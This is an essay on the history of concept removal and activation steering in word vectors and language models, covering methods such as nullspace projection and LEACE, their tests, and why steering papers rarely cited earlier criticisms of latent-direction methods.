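In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi and colleagues took the differences between ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", and found the main direction g along which they vary. For every word that should be neutral, such as "nurse", they then replaced the vector v with

v − (v · g)g

and rescaled it to length 1. Here g also has length 1, so v · g measures how far the word leans toward one gender. After the subtraction, the word has no component along g. They also adjusted pairs like "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word was equally close to both, and proved that this works.

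The method succeeded by its developers' own measures. The share of the top 150 "he is to she" analogies that most raters judged to be gender stereotypes fell from 19% to 6%. Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogies hardly changed.

Bolukbasi et al. also knew that gender could affect the similarity between two gender-neutral words, which they called "indirect bias". For example, "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football". After debiasing, "receptionist" ranked lower among the occupations related to "softball", but they had no overall measure of how much indirect bias remained.

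A short calculation suggests why a lot of it would. The similarity between two word vectors u and v is

u · v = (u · g)(v · g) + the rest

and the projection removes only the first term. Among 327 occupations, the average size of the component along g was 0.08. For two typical occupations, the first term is therefore about 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.006, so removing it barely changes which words are close together.

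### Recovering what the projection left

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested these word vectors and a second set, which Jieyu Zhao and colleagues had trained to collect gender in a single number that users could drop. Gonen and Goldberg labelled words as male or female by which way they had originally leaned, leaving out words like "mother" that are gendered by definition. They then checked whether the labels could be recovered from the treated vectors.

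| Test | Bolukbasi: before | Bolukbasi: after | Zhao: before | Zhao: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting the 1,000 most gendered words into two clusters | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifying 4,000 words after training on 1,000 others | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation between a word's original lean and its neighbours' | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| The same correlation for professions only | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

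Random guessing would score about 50% in the first two tests. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Female names were also still more strongly associated with family words, and male names with career words.

These tests do not prove that the vectors still represent gender. A classifier could learn that words about fashion used to lean female and words about sport used to lean male, and then classify words by topic. This makes little difference to the practical concern. Gonen and Goldberg worried that software that sorts job applications could disadvantage women by using such associations, even without access to the gender direction. They concluded that the direction measures a word's gender association well but does not determine it.

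### Repeated projection

A year later, both critics co-wrote *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), which proposed a new removal method called iterative nullspace projection. The method trains a linear classifier to predict gender, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats both steps on what is left until no linear classifier does better than guessing. Removing ten directions found this way cut a classifier's accuracy to 54.4%, compared with 80.7% after removing ten directions derived from hand-picked word pairs.

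They then repeated the 2019 tests. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, and the clusters no longer matched gender. The associations between names and stereotyped words were no longer statistically significant. But the correlation between a profession's original gender lean and its neighbours' lean fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

The new method passed Gonen and Goldberg's classification test, since the type of classifier they had used, which can draw curved boundaries, now did no better than chance. But Ravfogel and colleagues also tried a small neural network, which recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. They reported this and said that their method protects only against linear classifiers.

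In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used the same method to find out what a model relies on. If the language model BERT uses parts of speech to predict words, removing information about them from its activations should make its predictions worse. Any large deletion might do that, so they also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison. The table gives results for the version in which BERT could see the word it had to predict.

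| Property removed | Directions removed | Accuracy of a probe for the property | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 264 | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

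A probe could detect the start of a phrase well, but removing this information did not harm BERT's predictions. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. The result for grammatical relations is weak evidence because BERT has only 768 numbers at each position, and the random control shows that deleting any 738 directions ruins its predictions.

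### Equal means and linear classifiers

Repeated projection removes so many directions partly because a classifier's direction usually differs from the difference in means. In the earlier example with politeness and length, the means differ by (1, 0) and the best classifier's direction is (1, −0.8). Removing that direction still leaves a difference in means of (0.39, 0.49), which the next classifier can use. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, removed the difference in means instead. One projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the older method, and changed the rest of the space less.

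Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why this works. They showed that linear classifiers cannot use a concept if and only if the groups with and without it have the same mean. One half of the argument takes four steps:

1. A linear classifier gives each example x a score, w · x + b.
2. The average score of a group is therefore the score of the group's mean.
3. If both groups have the same mean, they have the same average score, whatever w and b are.
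4. The usual penalties for wrong scores are convex, which means that a group's average penalty is never lower than the penalty for its average score. Giving every example that one average score would do at least as well, and this amounts to ignoring the input.

Conversely, if the means differ, a classifier can beat a constant guess by raising its scores slightly in the direction of the difference.

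The proof covers convex penalties, such as the one used in logistic regression, but it does not guarantee that every linear rule has chance accuracy. Suppose one group has the values −1, −1 and 2, and the other has 1, 1 and −2. Both means are 0, yet the rule "negative values belong to the first group" classifies four of the six values correctly. Ordinary logistic regression would not produce this rule, because its penalty is lowest when it ignores the input.

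Many changes make the means equal, including setting every vector to zero. LEACE is the linear change, with a constant shift allowed, that alters the vectors least on average. For two groups, with x measured from the overall mean, it is

x − δ(w · x)/(w · δ)

where δ is the difference in means and w is the best classifier's direction. In the politeness example, it turns (x₁, x₂) into (0.8x₂, x₂). The first number keeps the part that length predicts and loses the rest. Setting the first number to zero would also equalise the means, but with groups of equal size it would change the vectors about twice as much, measured by the mean squared change.

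Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to repeat the part-of-speech experiment on BERT. For 18 parts of speech, the older method removed 360 directions, while LEACE removed only 17. The older method had its largest effect at layer 6, whereas LEACE had its largest effect at layer 11, so some of the earlier finding probably reflected damage caused by the older method.

LEACE also made it practical to remove a concept at every layer, and the paper that introduced it did so in models with up to 30 billion parameters. In the smallest LLaMA model tested, removing part-of-speech information raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69.

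### From removal to steering

*Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) brought this line of work to steering. Two of its authors, Shauli Ravfogel and Ryan Cotterell, had also worked on LEACE. Singh and colleagues pointed out that removing a concept can be the wrong way to change a model's behaviour. A model that can no longer tell toxic text from harmless text might write more toxic text, so it is better to move the toxic activations toward the harmless ones.

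They looked for the smallest change to the toxic group that would give both groups the same mean. The answer is to add the difference in means to every toxic example, which is the steering step with α = 1, applied only where the unwanted concept is present. They presented this result as a justification for the steering vectors that Li and colleagues and Subramani and colleagues had used without one.

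The proof does not show that a steering vector will reliably change the model's output. Adding the difference in means makes the group means equal in any dataset, even one whose individual differences are nearly at right angles. The vectors that Tan and colleagues found to backfire on almost half the questions could satisfy the theorem.

Singh and colleagues also derived a second method, which matches the groups' spread as well as their means. They proved that after this change, two examples from the same group are on average no closer than two from different groups, which solves an average version of the neighbour problem from 2019. In a test on short biographies, about 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours described someone of the same gender, which is what chance would give.

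They then steered a large version of GPT-2 away from toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 25% to 16% with the difference in means, and to 9% with the second method. The best competing method lowered the share to 2%, but it needed extra training or more computation during text generation.

### Whether removed concepts return

Concepts can become usable again even after a successful linear removal. Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's representations of biographies and measured the gap between men and women in a classifier's success at recognising professions. The gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after the removal, but rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the altered representations.

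One possible reason is that a concept can disappear from a whole dataset and still be readable within parts of it. Suppose 80% of the women in a dataset are nurses and 20% are surgeons, with the shares reversed for men. The figures below are invented averages of one activation:

| | Nurses | Surgeons | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Men | 8 | 3 | 4 |

The overall means are equal, but within each profession the men average 3 more than the women. Ravfogel and colleagues described this possibility in 2020, also using nurses as the example, and for some experiments they trained each classifier on people from a single profession. LEACE does not use profession labels, so it lacks this protection.

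He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found this effect in all four image models they tested on CelebA, the face photographs White used. They also proved that, when a task and a sensitive attribute are associated, no method can equalise the attribute's means both overall and within each task group while keeping a linear signal for the task. Their alternative equalises the means within each task group. They note that even LEACE's basic guarantee holds only for the data used to fit it and may not hold for new examples.

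It is harder to remove a concept so that nonlinear classifiers, as well as linear ones, cannot recover it. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports that a suitable classifier could still partly recover concepts after earlier nonlinear methods had been applied. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025), recovery became steadily harder as the method kept fewer dimensions of the original space.

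Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, give conditions under which no classifier of any kind could recover the concept. The treated vector must be statistically independent of the concept, and the treated vector and the concept's label must together be enough to rebuild the original vector exactly. They acknowledge that training may not meet these conditions in practice. Their method can also steer by rebuilding the vector with a different label.

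In a language model, later layers may restore what someone removes earlier. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) cites several studies of this "self-repair". In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), researchers removed part of the activations at depth 8 and found that 98.7% to 99.8% of it had returned by the final layer, more than the 30% to 95% they had predicted. The removed part was the joint effect of two components beyond the sum of their separate effects, so labelled concepts like gender may behave differently. Belrose and colleagues had partly prepared for this problem in 2023 by removing the concept at one layer, computing the next layer from the result, and fitting a new removal there, all the way through the model.

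### Why this lesson survived

Shared authors may help explain why the lesson carried over, but they are probably not the whole explanation. Gonen and Goldberg helped write the first major response to their own critique, and Ravfogel co-wrote five of the papers described here, from 2020 to 2026. But the concept activation vector paper and *Inference-Time Intervention* also shared two authors, and the habit of retraining a vector hundreds of times still disappeared. The removal lesson also spread beyond the original group. None of the earlier authors worked on the papers by Haghighatkhah, Akbari or He and their colleagues, yet all three papers tested what could still be recovered after removal.

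Having a clear test probably mattered more. A concept counts as removed only if no classifier of a given kind can detect it, so one successful classifier refutes the claim of removal. Training a classifier takes little compute, and chance accuracy is known in advance. Most steering claims were about averages or selected examples, so a single failure did not refute them. Before 2024, steering researchers had no standard test that a new vector had to pass on individual inputs.

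Removal also had a mathematical target. Belrose and colleagues showed that equal means are necessary and sufficient for linear removal, so others could keep that condition and improve something else. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) also requires the vectors to keep their covariance with a chosen task. Steering had no agreed definition of success, and the one that Singh and colleagues supplied concerns the model's activations rather than the text it writes.

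These advantages come partly from the task. Researchers can check a removal by looking only at the treated vectors, whereas a steering vector has to act through all the remaining layers and change the output in the right way. One case also isn't enough to fully separate the causes, because the people who kept applying the lesson had often designed the test themselves. But steering researchers could have set a similar test in 2023 by counting how many unseen inputs a vector moved in the wrong direction. Panickssery and colleagues already had the questions and the models' answer probabilities needed for this.

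## Whether a change of researchers explains the loss

Some researchers worked on concept removal for years, and their test remained in use. If steering lost the lessons because different people took up the work, its papers should have new authors, and the concept-removal researchers should have moved on. Many of the authors were new, but the concept-removal researchers were still active. Some were complaining publicly by 2023, and two had co-written one of steering's founding papers.

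### Newcomers to language-model research

Activation Addition, one of the founding papers, fits the turnover explanation well. A later revision lists seven authors, two of them independent researchers. The others listed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI), the University of Bristol, Arb Research (a consultancy), the AI company Anthropic, and MATS, a training programme that brings people into AI safety research. None of the seven wrote any of the older papers by Radford, White, Kim, Linzen, Rogers or their co-authors. However, affiliations don't reliably show what people have read, and Turner and colleagues cited some of the older successes.

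Newcomers were common across language-model research as a whole. In *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research* (2023), Movva, Balachandar and colleagues collected 16,979 papers whose titles or abstracts contained terms such as "language model" or "BERT". Researchers had posted these papers to a public archive between January 2018 and early September 2023. The study counted an author as new if that person had never co-written a paper in the archive's section for language research. In 2022, 41% of first authors were new, and in 2023, 49.5% were. Among last authors, who are often the senior members of a team, the share rose from 29% to 38.6%.

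In 2023 there were 2,746 new first authors and 2,796 experienced ones. Of the new ones, 57% had already published in another field. The other 1,176, about a fifth of all first authors that year, had no earlier paper in the archive. Movva and colleagues matched people by name, so they could mistake someone who had changed their name for a newcomer, and would miss a newcomer who shared a name with an established researcher. These errors probably affect each year about equally, so they distort the exact percentages more than the rise.

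Authors new to language research could already have known about latent directions from computer vision. That field accounted for 30% of their earlier papers, compared with 21% for experienced authors, and smile vectors and concept activation vectors both came from work on images. Newcomers with that background may have been more likely than language researchers to know the warnings about single examples and correlated labels. Steering researchers did start using remedies for both problems quickly, but the remedies are easy to rediscover, so this is weak evidence that anyone brought them from computer vision.

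Steering may also have had a smaller share of newcomers than the overall average. Movva and colleagues found that new authors wrote more about applications of ChatGPT and models that handle images, while authors with a background in language research wrote more about interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Of these topics, steering is closest to interpretability.

A field can also lose old lessons because it grows, even if nobody leaves. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, counted 715 people who published at the main language-research venues in 1980 and 17,829 in 2022. Some of the 26 researchers they interviewed recalled conferences where everybody knew each other. A senior researcher in industry said that most peer reviewers are now junior people who "have not seen the effort that went into [earlier] papers". Such reviewers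 are unlikely to ask why a new paper omits an old check.

Gururaja and colleagues recruited interviewees partly through recommendations from other participants, and required everyone to have at least three publications in language, speech or information retrieval. Their interviews therefore show what established researchers thought of the newcomers, but provide little evidence of what the newcomers themselves had read.

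The interviewees also described a cycle that would delay checks even if the same people did all the work. After an influential paper, many researchers apply its method to new tasks. When the obvious applications run out, they start to look for flaws. The interviews ended in May 2023, before most of the founding steering papers appeared, so the interviewees were describing earlier methods. If steering followed the same cycle, a delay of a year or so before the first careful tests would be normal and would not imply that researchers had forgotten the earlier lessons.

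### Two communities studying the same models

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes a more specific kind of turnover. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work that explains how a network's components produce its output. He first used it publicly in 2020, for networks that process images. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the term came to describe a group of people as much as a method. They count a paper as part of the mechanistic community if its lead authors entered the field through that community or through AI alignment, whatever techniques they use.

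The older community was made up of language researchers, who had been publishing analyses of neural networks since about 2016. They had their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018 and a track at the main language-research conference from 2020. The mechanistic community moved from images to language in 2021. Many of its members came from outside language research, or from outside machine learning, often because they believed that advanced AI could threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers, and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all because it might speed up dangerous capabilities.

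Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often started their reviews of language-model research in 2021 or 2022. Nearly all the warnings about word vectors and image generators date from 2015 to 2020, so a newcomer who relied on one of these guides would have started with work published just after them. Many of the earlier researchers, in turn, did not know that the new community was growing.

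Some of the earlier researchers complained that newer work ignored or repeated existing research. Yonatan Belinkov had worked on probes since at least 2017 and published a survey of their shortcomings in 2022. In 2023, he welcomed the *Representation Engineering* paper by Zou and colleagues on social media, but wrote that it failed to engage with a large body of work from the previous five years. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the earlier work included direct precedents and better baselines. Shauli Ravfogel, who had developed repeated projection, said that another piece of work from the mechanistic community had appeared before. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again".

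These complaints count against the idea that the lessons were lost because the people who had learned them left the field. Linzen, whose baselines had exposed the flaws in the analogy test, was also still in the field and co-wrote the report on the first BlackboxNLP workshop. A better explanation is that a second group of researchers formed alongside the first and read different work. If so, the founding authors could have consulted experts throughout 2023.

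The evidence for the divide is mostly testimony. Saphra and Wiegreffe did not count authors or references in their position paper. They chose which posts to quote, and both had published in the older community. The division also does not fit steering perfectly, because the term "steering vectors" came from inside established language research. Matthew Peters, who co-wrote the 2022 paper that introduced it, had led the work on ELMo, an influential language model from 2018.

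### Researchers who worked on both sides

If the lessons were lost because the researchers changed, people who worked on latent directions both before and after the rise of steering should have kept using their earlier checks. The table gives some examples.

| Researcher | Earlier work | Later work on steering |
|---|---|---|
| Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas | Concept activation vectors, with Kim and colleagues (2017) | *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), a founding paper |
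| Christopher Manning | GloVe word vectors (2014) | *AxBench*, with Wu and colleagues (2025), a comparison of methods |
| Shauli Ravfogel | *Null It Out* (2020), on concept removal | *Representation Surgery* (2024), a mathematical account of steering |
| Yonatan Belinkov | Probes of translation models (2017) | *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), a way to choose features |

A list like this shows that some people worked in both areas, but not how common that was, because it leaves out everyone who worked in only one. Author lists also don't show who on a team designed the experiments or what anyone remembered.

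Wattenberg and Viégas are the most useful case because they are the only people in the table who co-wrote a founding paper. In 2021 they also published *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* with Tolga Bolukbasi, who had led the work on removing gender from word vectors. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the BERT paper as evidence that a single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts.

*Inference-Time Intervention* dropped the 2017 practice of training each vector about 500 times, which seems to rule out a change of researchers as the whole explanation. But the practice does not suit the newer method very well. Kim and colleagues retrained to vary their random negative examples. Li and colleagues had labelled false answers instead, and they mostly used a difference in means, which retraining would not change.

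The closest equivalent would be to change the examples and see how far the direction moves. Li and colleagues did this on a small scale, computing the direction for one attention head from smaller subsets of the questions and comparing each result with the direction from the full set. Relatively few questions were enough to give a similar direction. This comparison checks for noise, but not for a bias that all the questions share.

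They also tested for several other weaknesses:

- They included random directions as a control.
- They applied the same directions and settings to three other sets of questions, without any new tuning. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on questions that people had typed into Google, from 89.6% to 91.1% on trivia, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on a test covering 57 subjects.
- They compared steering with few-shot prompting, giving each method 5% of the TruthfulQA questions. On their combined score for truthful and informative answers, prompting got 49.5% and steering got 43.5%. Using both gave 51.4%.
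- In an appendix, they printed the answers with and without steering and counted how many changed in each direction. In the last three of the 38 categories, 18 of 48 answers went from false to true and one went from true to false.

That last count comes close to the test for reversals that Tan and colleagues ran a year later. The count is less sensitive, because steering can make a true answer less likely without changing which answer the model gives. Li and colleagues left the counts in the appendix and did not turn them into a general measure of reliability. Still, their paper kept some of the older checks, even though it lacks the 500 runs.

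*Inference-Time Intervention* gives the turnover explanation some support, because a team with two authors from the older research tested for many of the known problems. But the support is limited, since there were only four founding papers. Even if everyone agreed that this one was the most careful, picking one at random would give the same match a quarter of the time. Panickssery and colleagues also compared their vectors with prompts, though none of them appears in the table.

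Concept removal supports the prediction more clearly. The critics stayed in the field and their test stayed in use, although groups that shared no authors with them used it too. Image editing counts against the prediction, because Glow's demonstration code used unbalanced averages despite White's warning from the same field.

### Whether returning specialists repaired the loss

Three of the five people in the table joined steering research only in 2024 or 2025, so they could not have prevented the omissions of 2023, though they may have helped correct them.

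Manning is the weakest example because the warnings about analogies did not come from the work on GloVe. He was also one of eight authors on *AxBench*, so his involvement in both projects does not show where the idea for the comparison came from. In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues credit Pres and colleagues and another 2024 work with pointing out that existing tests of steering covered only a few methods on a very small scale. Tan and colleagues had also published their results by then. Work on better tests had therefore started before *AxBench*, which greatly expanded it.

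*AxBench* may have come more from the general habits of language research than from any lesson about word vectors. Senior researchers told Gururaja and colleagues that their field had once relied on small demonstrations that people judged by eye. Shared benchmarks, or standard tests for comparing methods, replaced these in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Some participants said the field had grown too large for people to judge each other's work through personal contacts. Steering in 2023 was also a small area with many striking examples and no common test. Seven of the eight people who wrote *AxBench* worked at Stanford's computer science department, and they built a kind of benchmark that language researchers had used for decades.

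Belinkov and Ravfogel are better examples of repair, because both had complained about neglected work in 2023 and then worked on steering themselves. Belinkov worked with Arad and Mueller on selecting features by their effects, which applies the lesson from research on probes that information can be present in a network's activations without affecting its behavior. Ravfogel and co-authors gave the difference in means a mathematical justification that the founding papers lacked.

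By 2024 the two communities had also begun to mix. BlackboxNLP had invited mechanistic researchers to a panel in 2023, and mechanistic workshops often had speakers from the older community. Belinkov and Samuel Marks of Anthropic both worked with Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues on *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of mechanistic work on language models. But when Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote, the mechanistic researchers who had started to publish at general machine-learning conferences still mostly avoided the specialised language venues, where the older community presented its work on the same problems.

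## What the steering papers cited and what they left out

If steering researchers formed a second group that read different work, their reference lists should show it. A simple test is to check which of eleven older works their papers cite. Six of these works demonstrate that a direction can capture a concept: Mikolov, Yih and Zweig's 2013 paper on word arithmetic, Radford et al. on face arithmetic, Larsen et al. on attribute vectors, White on the smile vector, Kim et al. on concept activation vectors, and Shen et al. on face editing. The other five are criticisms by Linzen, Rogers et al., Gonen and Goldberg, Nissim et al., and Fournier et al.

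All five criticisms concern word vectors. For image models, the warnings mostly appeared in the same papers that demonstrated the directions.

Selective citation predicts demonstrations without criticisms, while unfamiliarity with the older field predicts neither.

### Six reference lists

The table covers the four founding papers, the reliability study by Tan and colleagues, and *AxBench*. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues later changed the title and revised the references of *Activation Addition* (2023), and the table uses the revised list.

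| Steering paper | Version | Demonstrations cited | Criticisms cited | References | From 2019 or earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | 2024 revision | Mikolov, Larsen, White | none | 67 | 30% |
| Zou and colleagues | 2023 | Mikolov, Radford, Kim, Shen | none | 142 | 42% |
| *Inference-Time Intervention* | revised version | none | none | 56 | 20% |
| Panickssery and colleagues | 2024 revision | none | none | 28 | 18% |
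| Tan and colleagues | eighth version | none | none | 43 | 2% |
| Wu and colleagues (*AxBench*) | 2025 preprint | Mikolov, Larsen, White | none | 66 | 24% |

(The last two columns are hand counts, so they could be off by one or two.)

None of the six papers cites any of the five criticisms. Three of the papers cite older demonstrations, making 10 of 18 possible citations. At the same rate, those three would have cited the criticisms about eight times.

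Selective citation could explain why the steering papers cite the demonstrations more than the criticisms. But the demonstrations are probably much better known, so authors who cited whatever they remembered would also produce a lopsided list.

The other three papers cite neither kind, which looks more like unfamiliarity or a belief that the older work was irrelevant. The 2025 paper by Braun and colleagues cites no studies of word vectors either, so it belongs with them at least on that subject.

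An early version of Turner and colleagues' paper covers the older work in a short passage headed "Latent space arithmetic". The passage cites Larsen and White for adding smiles to faces, which it describes as the most famous case of steering an image generator, and says that arithmetic on word vectors can capture "some parts of semantic reasoning". It does not mention that, in White's work, removing a smile made faces look more male.

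They then listed how their method differs. It computes vectors by running the model instead of training them, works on activations instead of word vectors or weights, and lets users specify what they want in ordinary language. None of these differences is a reason to expect the old problems to go away. The first is not a difference from the smile vector, since White also computed that by averaging and subtracting once the image model had been trained.

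### Whether the older work was simply too old

Authors who cite only recent work will miss criticisms from 2016 to 2020 without meaning to. Tan and colleagues fit this pattern well. Of their 43 references, 40 date from 2022 to 2024, and the oldest is from 2019. They credit three works from 2023 with introducing steering vectors and related ideas, and do not cite the 2022 paper by Subramani and co-authors that introduced the term "steering vectors". Their only reference on image generation is also from 2023, and they cite it for the idea of combining several directions.

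It also fits the paper by Panickssery and colleagues, which has only five references from before 2020. Four are for software, and the fifth describes GPT-2.

Zou and colleagues cite about 60 works from 2019 or earlier, including a physicist's 1972 essay on complex systems and a 1979 experiment on whether sunny weather makes people more helpful. A preference for recent work therefore cannot explain their omissions. They also cite seven works that edit generated pictures by changing a latent representation, so they had looked well outside language research. Turner and colleagues were also willing to cite old work, such as a 1968 statistics paper.

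Steering researchers may have missed some of the older papers because the terms had changed. Larsen and co-authors called the difference between two averages a "visual attribute vector". *Inference-Time Intervention* calls the same calculation "mass mean shift", Panickssery and colleagues call it "mean difference", and *AxBench* calls it "DiffMean". Critics of word vectors wrote about "analogies" and "offsets". Someone who searched for "steering vector" in 2023 would have found few of the older papers, and would have had to know already that they concerned the same operation.

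### Criticisms of other methods

The founding papers cite criticisms only of other people's methods. Zou and colleagues discuss saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect a network's decision, and cite four works that question their reliability. Been Kim, who led the work on concept activation vectors, co-wrote three of the four. On the same page, Zou and colleagues cite concept activation vectors as a way of finding concepts, but don't mention that the method included a check against random vectors.

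*Inference-Time Intervention* and the paper by Turner and colleagues both warn that editing a model's weights can damage it, and cite the same two studies from 2023. Panickssery and colleagues describe the limits of Activation Addition just before explaining how their own method differs.

The omission need not reflect bad faith. In a paper that proposes a method, the related-work section mostly explains why the method is needed, and a weakness of saliency maps or weight editing helps make that case. A weakness of latent directions would count against the new method too, so it belongs in the limitations section, where authors usually report problems they ran into themselves.

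Some steering papers also cite a critical work without using its criticism. Yonatan Belinkov's survey of probes has the word "shortcomings" in its title, but Zou and colleagues cite it when describing probes as a common tool. *Inference-Time Intervention* cites it for the same purpose and misdates it to 2016 instead of 2022.

*Inference-Time Intervention* acted on one of the main worries about probes, that a direction may be correlated with a concept without affecting what the model does. The paper raised this problem about Contrast-Consistent Search, then included the direction that method finds in its steering comparison.

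*Representation Engineering* has 142 references, including Belinkov's own survey and the concept-removal papers *Amnesic Probing* and *LEACE*. It describes *Amnesic Probing* in one sentence, as showing that removing a probe's direction can reduce performance on selected tasks, but omits that paper's finding that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much the model relies on a property. Belinkov's complaint that *Representation Engineering* failed to engage with earlier research can therefore be fair even though it cites that research.

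### "No analogue in machine learning"

Zou and colleagues wrote that the Hopfieldian view in neuroscience "currently has no analogue in machine learning", which looks like a denial that the older work existed. The Hopfieldian view explains thought by patterns of activity across whole populations of neurons, which form a space of representations. They contrasted it with the Sherringtonian view, which explains thought by connections between individual neurons. They compared the Sherringtonian view with research that traces circuits inside a network, and offered representation engineering as a counterpart to the Hopfieldian view.

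In context, the claim is about a research programme, not the technique of adding a direction. The paper acknowledges the technique's history. It reproduces a figure of word-vector arithmetic on the next page and states that it "builds on this long line of work".

Even the narrower claim is hard to accept. In 2017, Kim and co-authors had already treated a concept as a direction across all of a layer's activations and studied it without tracing circuits. Zou and colleagues cite a 1984 work by Geoffrey Hinton on distributed representations, in which many units together represent each thing. A reader who stopped at their introduction would think there was no earlier machine-learning literature to check, even though their next section lists a good deal of it.

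### The history in *AxBench*

*AxBench* has an appendix titled "Historical notes on steering". Wu and colleagues say they wrote it to "properly cite where these ideas came from", and mention the observations of Saphra and Wiegreffe about interpretability as a field. It is the most complete account of the origins of steering in any of the six papers:

- Research on word vectors from 2013 to 2016 found that parts of the space seemed to encode meaningful concepts.
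- Larsen and co-authors first used the difference in means to steer an image generator, and computer-vision researchers widely adopted it. The appendix cites White and three other works for this.
- Subramani and co-authors proposed steering vectors for language models in 2022.
- Soon afterwards, Alexander Turner and others steered an agent that searches mazes.
- From late 2023, researchers in mechanistic interpretability took up variations of the approach for AI safety, and others later used it as a cheaper alternative to fine-tuning.

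The appendix cites the sources of the method but leaves out the papers that found problems with it. It cites the 2016 paper on removing gender from word vectors but not the reply by Gonen and Goldberg, and it cites work on word arithmetic but not the critiques by Linzen and Rogers. Linzen's name appears in the references only as an editor of a 2018 workshop's proceedings.

The rest of the paper also omits this history. When Wu and colleagues define the difference in means, one of the methods they test, they cite a recent paper by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark. Someone who reads only the main text would think the method was new and came from research on language models.

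### What a citation can and cannot show

A missing citation does not prove that a paper's authors were unaware of the work. *Inference-Time Intervention* does not cite the 2017 paper on concept activation vectors, though two of its authors co-wrote that paper. They and their co-authors evidently thought other work was closer to theirs. They traced the idea of changing activations to methods from 2019 for controlling generated text, and linked the difference in means to a transformation used in deep learning, citing a 2017 method for transferring the style of one picture to another.

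Nor does citing a paper mean applying its lessons. White's paper contains a clear warning about correlated labels, and four of the six steering papers show fairly clearly whether their authors guarded against that problem:

| Steering paper | Cites White | Guarded against correlated differences |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | yes | no: one of the wedding vectors also contrasts a plain sentence with a negated one |
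| Wu and colleagues | yes | no: different models wrote the examples with and without the concept |
| Panickssery and colleagues | no | yes: the two prompts in a pair differ only in the answer letter |
| Tan and colleagues | no | yes: they randomised the answer letters |

These four papers suggest that, at least for this warning, citations are a poor guide to whether a lesson carried over. They are far too few to suggest that citing White makes researchers careless.

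*AxBench* shows that a citation can make little difference. In its training data, the presence of a concept is correlated with both who wrote the example and the type of task. A language model assigns each concept to text, code or mathematics. All 72 examples with the concept are responses to instructions of that type, while the 72 without it are responses to a general mix of 70% text, 15% code and 15% mathematics.

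The arithmetic of the smile vector applies here too. For a concept in the code category, code instructions make up 100% of one group and 15% of the other, so the difference in means contains the concept plus 0.85 of whatever separates code from the other types. For a text concept, the fraction is 0.30. White would have balanced the groups so that each type had the same share in both.

Wu and colleagues shared one set of negative examples across all the concepts to avoid generating more, and they drew it from all three types of task to see how well each method generalised. They may have known about the problem and accepted it, in which case another citation would not have changed their design.

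Authors may also add citations after designing their experiments. According to Turner and colleagues' contribution statement, Gavin Leech did the literature review and wrote the main text based on an earlier forum post. Zou and colleagues list five authors for that post, and Leech is not among them. Several of the striking results came from Turner's first hour with the technique. So the team may well have chosen its contrast pairs before anyone looked up the smile vector for the paper, although some of the post's authors could already have known about it.

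The revised reference list includes several works from 2024 but still none of the five criticisms. The authors thank more than 20 people for comments on drafts, along with an anonymous conference reviewer. Either nobody suggested the criticisms or the authors did not think them worth adding, and the list does not show which.

A steering paper can cite earlier work and still overlook evidence in it. Tan and colleagues wrote that they were the first to report and analyse how much steerability varies from one example to the next, and they named four earlier works that had not studied this. *Inference-Time Intervention* is not one of the four, though they cite it elsewhere. Its appendix counts how many answers steering changed from false to true and from true to false. Among 13 questions about advertising, for example, six false answers became true and two true ones became false. These counts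 do not measure steerability, so the claim by Tan and colleagues still holds as worded, but anyone who read the appendix in 2023 could have seen that steering sometimes backfires.

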